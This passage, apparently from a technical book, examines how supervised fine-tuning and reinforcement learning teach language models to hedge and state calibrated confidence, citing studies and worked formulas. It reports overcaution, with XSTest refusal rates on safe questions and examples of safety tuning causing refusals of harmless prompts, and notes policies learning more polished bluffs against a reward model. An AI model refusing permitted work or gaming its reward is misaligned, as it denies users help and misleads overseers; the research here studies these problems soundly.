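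Developers usually train such classifiers on the same right-or-wrong labels that reinforcement learning uses, with a proper scoring rule as the loss, so it makes sense that the two methods perform equally well on familiar questions. Reinforcement learning did better on most unfamiliar ones, and it produces a model that states its own confidence without a second system. Damani and colleagues suggest that reasoning about doubt, sharing one network between answering and judging, or keeping up with a changing policy may explain the better transfer, but they didn't separate these causes. The two main comparisons don't include a model that learned to state its confidence purely by imitation, so they don't show whether training on well-made demonstrations would have transferred worse.

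### When SFT is itself a scoring rule

A study from Amazon's cloud division seems to favour SFT. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues trained Qwen3 models of three sizes to pick an answer from a list or to label a message as safe or unsafe. They used 500 examples per task and measured confidence as the probability the model assigned to the token for its final choice. SFT trained the model to output the correct label directly, while reinforcement learning let it reason first and gave it a reward of 1 for a right choice and 0 for a wrong one.

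SFT was better calibrated in all twelve combinations of model and test set, and reinforcement learning was more accurate in eleven. For the largest model on CommonsenseQA, SFT reached 81.3% accuracy with an ECE of 0.060, and reinforcement learning reached 83.8% with an ECE of 0.148.

The reason is the SFT loss, −log π(correct label). When the whole response is one label and the model's confidence is the probability of that label, this loss is the negative of the logarithmic score. The experiment therefore compared a proper scoring rule with a right-or-wrong reward. We can infer little from it about demonstrations that contain hedges, where the loss applies to the words "I think" and nobody scores whether they were justified.

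Yaldiz and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning alone could not correct the models' confidence. They drew 64 samples per question from the untrained models, and in 95% to almost 100% of these samples the final choice had a probability above 0.99, so there were few uncertain choices to reward. The reasoning had already determined the answer, and the last token only copied it. When they swapped in reasoning that led to a different answer, the model changed its choice in at least 92% of cases and was still almost certain of it.

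Their remedy adds a loss on the final token, which trains the model towards certainty after a right choice and towards equal probabilities after a wrong one. This lowered ECE by 3 to 8 percentage points compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, mostly without losing accuracy. But the loss isn't a proper scoring rule. With two options and a 60% chance of being right, the average target is 0.6 · 1 + 0.4 · 0.5 = 0.8, so a model that fitted the loss perfectly would be overconfident.

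### Constructed summaries, then a reward

A paragraph makes many claims, so a single confidence number can't cover them all. Band, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations*, instead judge the text by its effect on readers. Someone reads the paragraph, is later asked a question on the same subject, and assigns a probability to each possible answer. The text is well calibrated if those probabilities match how often the answers are right.

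"Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations" trained Llama 2 7B in two stages, which tests Schulman's proposal to teach a model how to hedge by demonstration and when to hedge by reinforcement learning. In the first stage, the model wrote several paragraphs in response to the same request. Claude 2 merged these into one paragraph in which the confidence of each claim reflected how many of the originals made it. If nine in ten named the same band, the merged paragraph would give that name with about 90% confidence. Llama was then fine-tuned on the merged paragraphs. These demonstrations fit what the model knows because they come from its own samples, and the merging needs no reference answers.

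In the second stage, they turned TriviaQA questions into requests for a paragraph and rewarded the model with log f(y), where f(y) is the probability that a reader of the paragraph gives to the correct answer y. Human readers would have been far too slow for training, so two smaller models replaced them. One listed the possible answers in a paragraph and the other gave each a probability. Both were trained on the forecasts of a larger language model simulating the reader. The reward therefore uses learned models to interpret the paragraph, but it scores the resulting forecast against the answer key. The usual penalty for diverging from the SFT model discouraged the policy from exploiting the reader models' mistakes.

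Each table cell gives accuracy followed by ECE. For TriviaQA, accuracy is the share of questions where the reader's favourite answer was right. For biographies, it is the share of claims that were true.

| Training | TriviaQA, simulated readers | TriviaQA, human readers | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on ordinary paragraphs | 61.2%, 0.388 | not tested | 38.1%, 0.619 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning for right answers | 63.3%, 0.367 | 59.6%, 0.404 | 39.9%, 0.601 |
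| SFT on merged paragraphs | 61.0%, 0.166 | 57.4%, 0.163 | 44.5%, 0.301 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning through the reader | 64.7%, 0.108 | 60.1%, 0.116 | 46.8%, 0.266 |

The simulated readers took every plain statement as certain, so their ECE equals their error rate for the two kinds of ordinary paragraph. The merged paragraphs account for about 80% of the total fall in ECE from the first row on TriviaQA and 90% on biographies. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions not in the training data, they account for only 58%, and the reward made a larger difference, reducing ECE from 0.313 to 0.213.

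Some of the reward's benefit came from correcting imperfect imitation. When Band and colleagues merged eight fresh paragraphs for each test question and gave the result directly to the simulated reader, ECE on TriviaQA was 0.112. The SFT model, trained to imitate such text in one go, had an ECE of 0.166, and reinforcement learning lowered it to 0.108. On SciQ, the final model did clearly better than the merged paragraphs (0.213 against 0.295), so there the reward improved on the data.

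The human results show the same pattern but are less certain. The gain from the merged paragraphs is far too large to be due to chance, but the 95% confidence intervals for the SFT model (0.135–0.192) and the final model (0.091–0.145) overlap slightly. Readers were also told to ignore what they already knew, which few people do in practice.

The biographies were a harder test because the models were trained only on trivia topics. Claude 2 split each biography into claims and checked them against Wikipedia. Calibration partly carried over, though an ECE of 0.266 is still poor. The higher accuracy may be less impressive than it looks, because Band and colleagues attribute the SFT model's gain to vaguer claims, which are more often true.

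The experiment didn't include reinforcement learning through the reader on a model without the first stage, so it shows how much the reward added to good demonstrations, but not how much the reward could have done without them.

### Matching the model's own consistency

In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) aim mainly to make stated confidence reflect how consistently the model gives the same answer when sampled again, rather than whether that answer is right. They call such confidence faithful. A model that answers 1864 in 60 of 100 samples should say it is 60% sure. If it answered 1846 every time, claiming certainty would be faithful even though the answer is wrong.

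Their method, RLMF, samples a group of responses to each question, in which every sentence carries a confidence score. Responses with above-average rewards become more likely. The main reward is for faithfulness, with smaller parts for accuracy, ordinary calibration and format. The model also has to predict how faithful its own scores are. If F is the share of sentences whose score is close to the measured consistency, and F̂ is the model's prediction of that share, then

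Z = 1 − (F̂ − F)²

and responses with above-average faithfulness have that part of their advantage multiplied by 1 + Z. Suppose that three sentences in four are faithful. A prediction of 0.95 gives a factor of 1.96, and a poor prediction of 0.25 still gives 1.75. The factor thus comes close to doubling the weight of faithfulness even for poor predictions, which may explain part of the gain.

After a short round of SFT to teach the format, they trained on 2,000 questions from PopQA, a set of factual questions, and tested on ten sets. They compared RLMF with the same reinforcement learning without the extra factor, and with Faithful Uncertainty Tuning, an SFT method by Eikema and colleagues that inserts hedges with simple templates. The score runs from 0 to 1, with 1 for perfect faithfulness:

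| Training | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| SFT on templates | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Reinforcement learning without the factor | 0.77 | 0.51 |
| RLMF | 0.84 | 0.83 |

The Qwen result is a reason not to assume that reinforcement learning is the safer choice. The version without the factor beat SFT by 0.75 to 0.57 on PopQA itself, but averaged over all ten sets it was worse than no training. RLMF performed well on every set. Liu and colleagues devised this version of the score themselves, and template-based hedges are a fairly weak form of constructed data, so the margin over SFT may be smaller against better demonstrations.

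A model's stated confidence can also be faithful without being accurate. For Llama, the Brier score between the model's consistency and its accuracy was 0.20 after plain reinforcement learning and 0.26 after RLMF, so its consistency predicted its accuracy less well after RLMF.

### Calibration by repeating the average

Unlike the ECE, the Brier score penalises a model for always stating its average accuracy. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time on half of its questions and 30% of the time on the other half. If it states 90% on the first half and 30% on the second, its average penalty is ½ · 0.09 + ½ · 0.21 = 0.15. If it states 60% every time, the penalty is 0.24. The difference of 0.09 is the variance of the model's accuracy across the questions.

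On HotpotQA, the RLCR model was right 62% of the time, so stating a confidence of 0.62 for every answer would have given a Brier score of 0.62 · 0.38 ≈ 0.24. RLCR's score was 0.21, so its confidence was only a little more informative than repeating the average, despite its very low ECE of 0.03. Rewarding Doubt separated right from wrong answers better on TriviaQA, with an AUC of 0.859. On CommonsenseQA, its ECE was slightly worse than that of simple prompting but its AUC was much better, which is why Bani-Harouni and colleagues advise against relying on ECE alone. Band and colleagues plotted accuracy against confidence for the same reason and found that their models used a wide range of confidence levels.

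### Questions without an answer key

Nearly all these experiments use questions with short reference answers. Many questions people ask have none, such as whether to take a job or how to read an ambiguous contract. Bani-Harouni and colleagues suggest that a language model or a reward model could judge correctness instead. A scoring rule would then train the policy to state the probability that the judge accepts its answer. If the judge accepts every right answer and a quarter of the wrong ones, an answer with a 30% chance of being right is accepted with probability 0.3 + 0.7 · 0.25 = 0.475, so the policy scores best by stating 0.475. A judge that favours confident text would also bring back the bias that the answer key was meant to remove.

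Consistency across samples is another signal that could be used, since a program can measure it without a reference answer. It works only to the extent that a model's errors vary from sample to sample, because it can't distinguish a misconception the model repeats every time from knowledge.

### Numbers and natural wording

Scoring rules need a probability, but people seldom talk in probabilities. The model that Band and colleagues trained wrote of a racing-car designer, "I estimate with 75% confidence that he has worked as a chief designer". This is clear, but a whole paragraph in this style is tiring to read, and OpenAI asks its models to avoid percentages unless someone requests them. The reward depends only on the accuracy of the forecast, so it doesn't penalize clumsy wording.

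Liu and colleagues handled the wording of hedges in a separate step. They built a table linking confidence scores to hedging phrases, then had a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rewrite each response with phrases suited to the context. Faithfulness barely changed, at 0.82 for Llama and 0.83 for Qwen. Human judges preferred the rewritten hedges to those of the template-trained model in 95% to 98% of comparisons on diversity, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context. A developer can also change the style later without repeating the reinforcement learning.

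The same step could supply demonstrations. A developer could train the model to state its confidence accurately as a number, rewrite its answers with natural hedges, and fine-tune it on the results, so that one model learns both to estimate its confidence and to express it naturally. People could then compare different wordings of the same answer at the same confidence, which would keep their preference for confident answers from affecting when the model hedges.

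## Behaviours the model almost never shows

In the examples so far, the model hedged at least 5% of the time before training. Suppose instead that it gives a well-hedged reply to the question about the Clifton Suspension Bridge once in a thousand samples and otherwise bluffs. A rate this low is a problem for the reward-model route because the policy rarely produces a hedge that training could reinforce, and the reward model has few hedges to learn from.

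### Samples with nothing to reinforce

Reinforcement learning adjusts the probabilities of responses that the policy has sampled. As in best-of-n, a behaviour with probability p appears at least once in K samples with probability 1 − (1 − p)^K. With 16 samples per prompt, the chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is about 56% if p is 5%, but only about 1.6% if p is 0.1%.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a simpler relative of PPO, shows what happens on the remaining prompts. It samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives each response an advantage, which determines how strongly training raises or lowers its probability:

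A_i = (r_i − r̄) / s

Here r_i is the response's reward, r̄ is the group's average and s is the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose a program gives 1 for a hedged reply and 0 for any other. If one reply in 16 hedges, it gets an advantage of +3.9 and each other reply gets −0.26, so a single hedge has a large effect. If none hedges, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, call this a zero-advantage group.

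The book *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a training run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps because the model failed every attempt. The fix was to start with an easier task, increase the difficulty gradually, and check before training that responses within a group differed in reward.

The average default rate can make the problem look smaller than it is. *I-SDPO* (2026) points out that the chance of an all-failed group has to be calculated for each prompt and then averaged. If a model hedges 10% of the time on a tenth of the prompts and never on the rest, its default rate is 1%, but taking 16 samples per prompt produces a hedge on only about 8% of prompts. If the model hedged 1% of the time on every prompt, the figure would be about 15%.

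A learned reward model rarely gives 16 replies exactly the same score, so a group with no hedged replies still changes the policy. But training then favours other differences between the bluffs, such as length or fluency. Dividing by s also gives small differences in score as much weight as large ones. The average score may rise while the model only learns to write more polished bluffs, and a developer would find this harder to notice than a reward stuck at zero.

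### How much reward a rare behaviour needs

At the optimum of the penalised objective, a reward advantage of Δ multiplies the odds of a behaviour by exp(Δ/β). A behaviour at 0.1% has odds of 1 to 999. An advantage of 3β multiplies these by about 20, which raises the rate only to about 2%. Reaching 50% takes

Δ = β ln 999 ≈ 6.9β

The table gives the same calculation for other default rates. It also gives the chance of finding the behaviour in 16 samples, and the number of preference pairs in which only one response would show it if the developer paired the policy's responses at random.

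| Default rate | Prompts with at least one example in 16 samples | Advantage needed to reach 50% | Pairs in 10,000 that differ on the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.6% | 6.9β | 20 |
| 1% | 15% | 4.6β | 198 |
| 5% | 56% | 2.9β | 950 |
| 20% | 97% | 1.4β | 3,200 |

At β = 0.1, an advantage of 6.9β is only 0.69 points, which under the Bradley-Terry model requires two in three judges to prefer the hedged reply. At β = 1, 999 judges in 1,000 would have to prefer it. When β is small, the main obstacle is therefore sampling rather than the penalty. The formula describes a policy that has taken every possible response into account, but a real run learns only from its samples, and it needs about a thousand of them to find one hedge.

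### What the reward model sees

A reward model can learn whether judges like hedging only from pairs in which one response hedges and the other doesn't. If the model hedges by default in a fraction p of its responses, the share of such pairs is 2p(1 − p), or about 2% when p is 1%.

The labels on these pairs are also noisy. If judges prefer the hedged reply 60% of the time, the share of labels favouring it in a sample of 200 pairs will usually fall between 53% and 67%. With only 20 pairs, there is about a one-in-eight chance that most labels favour the bluff. The two replies will usually also differ in length, wording and accuracy, and the reward model could learn to reward any of these instead of the hedging.

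This calculation may be too pessimistic, because a reward model starts from a language model already trained on many expressions of doubt. Training the reward model first on public comparisons, as Askell and colleagues did, may also help, but they did not test this on rare features.

### Starting rates and final rates

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, measured how the starting rate affects the outcome. They trained models to produce an exact 14-word film quotation, with a reward only when the whole line appeared. They also made a second version of each model by first fine-tuning it on film quotations, of which 20% were the target line. The table shows how often each version produced the line before and after reinforcement learning, out of 10,000 samples:

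| Model | Unmodified, before | Unmodified, after | Fine-tuned, before | Fine-tuned, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 3.52% | 99.9% | 28.75% | 99.6% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.48% | 10.0% | 14.04% | 98.7% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.31% | 0.71% | 7.96% | 92.5% |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.00% | 0.00% | 42.8% | 100.0% |

The unmodified models differ in size and earlier training as well as in starting rate, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the rate. Comparing two versions of the same model is more informative. Qwen2-1.5B learned almost nothing when it started at 0.31%, but reached 92.5% when fine-tuning had first raised its starting rate to 8%.

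Clay and colleagues also tried a partial-credit reward that rose as the output got closer to the quotation. With this reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached 48.8% instead of 10.0%, but Qwen2-1.5B reached only 7.0% and Qwen3-8B stayed at zero. Partial credit helped more on a competition mathematics problem that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct initially solved 4% of the time. A right-or-wrong reward raised this to 10%, and a reward for each of five intermediate steps raised it to 92%.

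A learned reward model could similarly give partial credit for hedging. If it scores "probably 1864" above a flat "1864", and a reply that names the doubtful part above both, training can move the model from common mild hedges towards rare good ones. This works only if the model sometimes produces the intermediate replies and the reward model scores better hedges higher.

Giving credit for intermediate steps doesn't help if that credit depends on successes that never happen. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (2025) tested four methods on a puzzle about a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. Two of the methods gave credit for intermediate steps, but they estimated it from how often the model went on to succeed, and the model never succeeded. All four methods failed, even though those two trained for about five times longer. On a smaller graph, where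 the starting model sometimes succeeded, all four worked.

### Does reinforcement learning create behaviours?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can teach a model new behaviours or only makes existing ones more frequent. They often test this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If training raises pass@1 but not pass@128, the model has become more reliable at tasks it could already do with enough attempts.

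In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) trained small models from scratch on synthetic arithmetic problems, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. On problems with up to 10 operations, which pre-training had covered, reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but not pass@128. On longer problems, it also raised pass@128 when the training problems had 11 to 14 operations, just beyond what the models could do reliably. Both sides of the dispute can therefore be right about the tasks they studied.

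Another experiment varied how much of the pre-training data put the arithmetic in a second setting, such as a school instead of a zoo. At 0% or 0.1%, reinforcement learning could not extend the models' skills to that setting. At 1%, it could, even for problems with 20 operations, although the pre-training examples from that setting had only two. The 1% is a share of training data, not the rate at which a model shows a behaviour by default, and the models had only 100 million parameters, so the threshold may not apply elsewhere. *Select and Improve* (2026) also concludes that the benefit of reinforcement learning depends closely on what the base model has already learned.

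Hedged wording is easy to train, because a model pretrained on much of the web can write "I think" and will usually do so on request. Training has to make it use those words more often. Training a model to hedge at the right times is harder, because it also needs some way to distinguish its reliable answers from its doubtful ones.

### Constructed examples before reinforcement learning

The most direct remedy is to fine-tune the model on a small set of constructed examples first, so that it shows the behaviour more often by default. Researchers call this seeding, priming or a cold start. Cheng and colleagues' SFT warm-up and Band and colleagues' training on merged paragraphs both served this purpose for uncertainty.

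*Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners* (Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues, 2025) studied seeding on Countdown, a puzzle in which players combine given numbers to reach a target. Two models of similar size, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, started with similarly low scores. After the same reinforcement learning, Qwen solved about 60% of the puzzles and Llama about 30%. Before this training, Qwen tended to check its results and abandon failing approaches, while Llama seldom did either.

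To test whether these habits caused the difference, they had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write solutions that showed chosen habits, then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 of them before reinforcement learning. Llama then matched Qwen. When the solutions contained an empty reasoning section or placeholder text of the same length, Llama still reached only about 30–35%, so longer responses alone did not explain the gain. Solutions that showed the habits but had wrong answers worked as well as correct ones.

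When the constructed examples combined four habits, reinforcement learning strengthened checking and backtracking but suppressed working backwards from the target and setting subgoals. The reward was for correct answers, with a small bonus for format, and did not depend on the habits. Constructed examples can therefore introduce a behaviour without making it last. If such examples taught a model to hedge, a right-or-wrong reward would not preserve the hedging, and a reward model that scores hedged answers lower would remove it.

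Cai and colleagues used far fewer examples. They let each model attempt every training problem up to 256 times, chose 20 problems near the limit of what it could solve, and fine-tuned it on a teacher model's solutions to them. They then applied reinforcement learning, and repeated the whole process three times. Across five models, pass@256 on mathematics tests rose by 9.8 percentage points on average, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. But their method also selected the training problems by difficulty, and they did not separate the effect of this selection from that of the 60 or so examples. For Qwen3-8B, ordinary reinforcement learning gave a higher pass@256 than their method on two of the three tests.

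The right number of examples is unclear. *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025), a survey of systems that search for and combine information, found that about half used a cold start and reported clear benefits, but calls the best amount an open question. *SPEAR* (2026), which trained a 4-billion-parameter model on mathematics, got its best result with 30% of the data in SFT and the rest in reinforcement learning. The paper attributes the worse results above 30% to less varied exploration, though a larger SFT share also left fewer problems for reinforcement learning.

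These amounts are hard to compare because the same demonstration can change one model much more than another. How often the model shows the behaviour after seeding is a more useful measure. A developer can sample 16 replies to each of a few hundred questions, count the questions that get both hedged and plain replies, and add demonstrations until most questions do.

The content of the examples also affects what reinforcement learning can strengthen. *ASTER* (2026) found that models seeded with short, sparse examples of tool use later used tools mainly for shallow checks, while a modest share of longer examples led to sustained use. If every seeded hedge starts with "I think", later training may strengthen that phrase and never produce a better one. The seeded hedges also have to match what the model knows, as any demonstrations of hedging do.

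### Prompts and context distillation

A prompt can sometimes raise the default rate without any demonstrations. A developer might add the instruction "If you are unsure of a detail, say which one", sample replies, and then train the model to give the same replies without the instruction. Askell and colleagues call this kind of training context distillation. Their version minimises

loss = KL(p₀(X | C) ‖ p_θ(X))

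where C is the prompt, X is other text, p₀ is the original model and p_θ is the model in training. The loss falls as the new model, without the prompt, comes to predict text in the way the original model did with it.

Context distillation trains a model to behave as if a prompt were in its context, which differs from fine-tuning on the prompt itself. For example, a model given the numbers from 1 to 63 predicts 64 next. Context distillation on that list trains the model to predict 64 even at the start of a new text, whereas fine-tuning on it makes the whole list more likely without making the model predict 64 there.

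Askell and colleagues distilled a prompt into language models. The prompt contained 14 conversations, about 4,600 words in total, in which an assistant was polite, helpful and accurate. On many tests, the distilled models performed about as well as the prompted ones. People who talked to both preferred the prompted models about 53% of the time, which is weak evidence of a small loss.

If an instruction raises hedging from 0.1% to 30% of replies, and distillation preserves that rate, 99.7% of groups of 16 replies will contain at least one hedge. But the distilled model also copies the prompted model's mistakes. If the instruction makes the prompted model hedge about simple sums as well as obscure dates, the distilled model will do the same without the instruction. A developer can reduce this by sampling several answers to each question and keeping hedges only where the answers vary.

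An even smaller intervention is to set the first words of a reply. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) found that setting the first two tokens can bring a model with only pre-training close to the performance of its counterpart trained with reinforcement learning. Models reached comparable accuracy in fewer updates when such an opening was forced during reinforcement learning. A developer could force half of the replies in each group to begin with "I think", so that the reward model would compare hedged and plain answers to every question. The updates would have to include the forced words, or the model would learn how to continue after "I think" but not to begin that way unprompted.

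### Sampling more

Oversampling draws more samples from an unchanged model to find the rare replies it already produces. With 256 samples per prompt instead of 16, a behaviour found in 1% of replies appears at least once for 92% of prompts, but one found in 0.1% still appears for only 23%. In Cai and colleagues' search on mathematics problems, some problems first yielded a correct answer between the 33rd and 256th attempt, which a group of 16 would usually miss. But on their test sets, 256 attempts were not enough in 538 of 2,800 combinations of model and problem.

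A developer can fine-tune on the replies that such a search finds, which match the model's usual way of writing because the model wrote them. At a rate of 0.1%, though, collecting 1,000 hedged replies takes about a million samples, and the developer needs a way to recognise them. A classifier that caught every hedge and wrongly flagged only 1% of the bluffs would return 1,000 hedges and nearly 10,000 bluffs, so only about 9% of the collection would show the behaviour. Oversampling therefore works best for behaviours that are uncommon but not extremely rare, or that a program can detect almost perfectly.

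### Constructed pairs for the reward model

If the developer collects new pairs after the policy starts hedging more often, the reward model will also have more comparisons that involve hedges. Constructed pairs can provide these comparisons sooner. Askell and colleagues, for example, suggest pairing expert examples with the model's own responses, but a reward model may then learn to recognise the experts' writing rather than the behaviour. Pairs that differ only in the hedge, like those Leng and colleagues built for stated confidence, avoid this problem.

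Even a small number of constructed pairs can outweigh the labellers' preferences. Suppose that 200 natural pairs differ on hedging and labellers prefer the hedged reply in 80 of them. The developer adds 1,000 constructed pairs in which the hedged reply always wins. The hedged reply then wins in 1,080 of 1,200 pairs, or 90%, and the fitted reward gap is about 2.2. At β = 0.1, this gap is enough to raise hedging from 0.1% to almost 100% on every question, including those the model reliably gets right. The set therefore also needs pairs in which the plain answer wins because the model knows the answer.

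### When constructed data is enough

Most of these remedies require the developer to construct examples, prompts or pairs, so one could argue for using constructed data alone when a behaviour is rare. SFT doesn't require the model to produce the behaviour first. If a thousand examples raise the rate to 20%, more examples or more passes might raise it far enough without a reward model.

Kwiatkowski, Butt and colleagues (2026) provide some support for this view in *Likelihood-Based Reward Designs for General LLM Reasoning*. They trained models to reason before answering and rewarded reasoning that made a reference answer more likely. When the reward was the probability itself, training failed on long answers, because raising a probability from one in a billion to one in a million adds almost nothing to the reward. The logarithm of the probability rises by 6.9 over the same range, and training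 worked when they used it as the reward. But on long answers it performed only about as well as SFT, and the models nearly stopped reasoning before they answered. When the only reward is closeness to a constructed answer, a developer may as well train on that answer directly.

Constructed data alone is also enough when the examples are already as good as the behaviour needs to be. A script can produce perfect examples of lowercase replies, so judges cannot improve on them. Constructed examples are enough for hedging too if the developer has measured which answers are doubtful and is satisfied with a few fixed phrases.

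Imitation is not enough when the examples show the right kind of response but do it badly. Gandhi and colleagues' wrong solutions are an extreme case. A model that imitated them perfectly would check its work and still get the puzzle wrong, yet after reinforcement learning these solutions proved as useful as correct ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that supervised training and reinforcement learning contributed differently when they split a fixed amount of computation between reinforcement learning and further supervised training. Mostly supervised training with a little reinforcement learning gave the best pass@1 on problems like those in the training data, but harder problems benefited from a larger share of reinforcement learning.

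A developer can test whether a reward model for hedging would add anything by first fine-tuning on the constructed examples, then asking judges to compare pairs of the new model's replies. If the judges consistently prefer some hedges to others, they can see differences that the model did not learn from the examples. If their choices look random, a reward model would have little to learn from them.

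## Behaviours that are right in one context and wrong in another

A model can accurately estimate how likely its answer is to be right and still give the wrong kind of reply, because how sure it needs to be depends on what the reader will do with the answer. Suppose two people ask when the Clifton Suspension Bridge opened, and the model is 60% sure of 1864. One adds, "It's only a pub quiz, so take a guess." The other adds, "The engraver starts on the plaque this afternoon." The quiz player wants a year without a hedge, but the person ordering the plaque needs to hear that the year is doubtful.

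Drug doses raise the same problem. A novelist asks how much morphine a nurse might give a patient in a scene, and a carer asks how much to give her father tonight. The model can give the novelist a plausible figure, but it should give the carer one only if it is almost certain the figure is right. Whether or not it gives her a figure, it should refer her to the prescription label or a pharmacist.

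A context-dependent boundary is a place where a small change to the prompt changes which reply is right. The question and the model's knowledge stay the same on both sides, so demonstrations have to match the situation as well as what the model knows.

### Examples from one side of the boundary

Suppose that a developer collects demonstrations only from situations like the plaque, where hedging is right. A small model of the training shows why the hedging spreads. Let the log-odds of a hedged reply be

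z = b + w · c

where c is 1 if the reader will rely on the answer and 0 if the prompt invites a guess. The number b is the model's general tendency to hedge, and w is the extra tendency when somebody relies on the answer. The SFT loss on a hedged demonstration is −log σ(z), and its gradients are

∂loss/∂b = −(1 − σ(z)) and ∂loss/∂w = −(1 − σ(z)) · c

In every demonstration c is 1, so the gradients for b and w are equal and training raises both by the same amount. If the model initially hedges 5% of the time in both situations, with w at zero, and training adds 4 to z for prompts like the plaque, hedging on those prompts rises to 74%. But half of the increase went into b, so hedging when someone invites a guess also rises, from 5% to 28%.

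The spread is worse between near-identical prompts because they share much more than they differ in. If the two prompts have nine features in common and the plaque prompt has one of its own, nine-tenths of the increase carries over, and the model hedges 66% of its replies to people who asked for a guess. Real networks are far more complicated, but they also share most of their weights between similar prompts.

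Adding demonstrations from the other context, in this case plain replies to quiz players, corrects the problem. The loss is then lowest when b is low and w is high, so the model has to use the context.

The balance between the two kinds of training example still matters when the model can't tell which context a prompt belongs to. A model trained on 9,000 hedged replies and 1,000 plain ones will tend to hedge about 90% of the time on such prompts. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) describes a similar effect with refusals. A small set of carefully designed safety examples made open models much safer, but too many made them refuse safe prompts.

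### Testing both sides

Röttger, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *XSTest*, built a test for this kind of exaggeration. They wrote 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, in ten groups of 25. One group uses words with a second, dangerous meaning, and another asks about violence inside video games. They then made minimal edits to produce 200 unsafe counterparts, such as turning a question about killing a Python process into one about killing a person. Annotators read every reply and recorded full refusals and partial ones, in which the model objects but also gives some help. On the safe questions, the models refused at these rates:

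| Model | Full refusal | Partial refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 70B without a system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

All these models date from 2023, so the rates are out of date, but the errors are still instructive. A system prompt is the standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. With its original system prompt, Llama 2 fully refused 24 of the 25 questions set in a safe context such as a game or a sport. It usually recognised the context, and in one reply it declined to discuss killing "whether in a video game or in real life". Röttger and colleagues attribute such refusals to lexical overfitting, in which models react too strongly to particular words. In the small model above, this means that b had grown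 too large for the context to outweigh it.

The unsafe counterparts matter as much as the safe questions. Mistral 7B looks nearly perfect in the table, but without the safety prompt it complied with even the most unsafe requests. GPT-4 refused all but one of them.

A developer could test hedging in the same way, with pairs like the quiz and the plaque, and count a pair as correct only if both replies are right. A model that always hedges gets half of the individual prompts right but none of the pairs.

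### The same spread in a reward model

A reward model also needs examples of both kinds of prompt. Suppose judges compare hedged and plain replies only for prompts like the plaque, and four in five prefer the hedged one, which gives a score gap of about 1.4. The reward model's loss has the same form as the SFT loss above, −log σ(gap), so if the gap is also a sum b + w · c, half the gap carries over to prompts that invite a guess, as before.

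Policy training then enlarges the error. At β = 0.1, a reward gap of 0.69 multiplies the odds of hedging by 1,024. A model that hedged in 5% of its replies to quiz players before training would hedge in 98% of them afterwards, even though no judge said that quiz players want hedges.

A reward model makes the missing examples easier to collect. Nobody has to write a good reply for each side, because the policy can produce both replies and a judge only has to choose between them. But the judge has to know the context and take it into account. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues at OpenAI, 2024) describes annotators who favoured replies that gave people at risk of self-harm the number of a US suicide hotline, which would not have helped users in other regions. The paper also reports that vague instructions led annotators to fall back on their own biases,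 which could make the trained model too cautious.

### Preference pairs that isolate the context

A developer can build preference pairs that force a reward model to use the context. They take one hedged and one plain reply about the bridge and put both under each prompt. For the plaque, the label favours the hedged reply, and for the quiz it favours the plain one. A general liking for hedges, b, then contributes

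−log σ(b) − log σ(−b)

to the loss. This is lowest at b = 0, where the reward model does no better than tossing a coin. Only a score that depends on the prompt can do better. Length, tone and wording can't explain the labels either, because both prompts have the same two replies.

In *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024), D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues tested a related idea, though both replies in a pair answer the same prompt. Like Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, they recommend pairs whose replies differ in few irrelevant ways. Their method, CLAIR, has a stronger model slightly revise a reply from the model in training. The revision becomes the preferred response and the original the rejected one.

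They built four datasets from the same 32,000 prompts to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct, with GPT-4-turbo as the reviser and the judge:

| How the pair was made | Overlap between the two replies |
|---|---|
| CLAIR: GPT-4-turbo revises the model's reply | 43% |
| GPT-4-turbo picks the better of two replies from the model | 39% |
| GPT-4-turbo writes a new reply, which beats the model's | 24% |
| A judge picks between replies from other models | 18% |

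Overlap is the number of tokens that appear in both replies, divided by the number that appear in either. CLAIR gave the best results of the four. Combined with a modified version of DPO, it improved the model by 7.65% on MixEval-Hard, a test whose model rankings closely match people's, and closed 45% of the gap to GPT-4-turbo. The dataset of new replies from GPT-4-turbo also had a stronger model's writing on the preferred side, so better writing alone can't explain CLAIR's advantage.

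However, the revisions were less minimal than the name suggests. In an example from D'Oosterlinck and colleagues, the reviser corrects a count of Parisian restaurants from two to three, but also adds praise of Paris as a culinary capital. The overlap between original and revision is only slightly higher than between two replies from the same model. The experiment also measured general quality, so it supports using controlled pairs but doesn't show that they teach a model in which contexts a behaviour is right.

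### An explicit threshold

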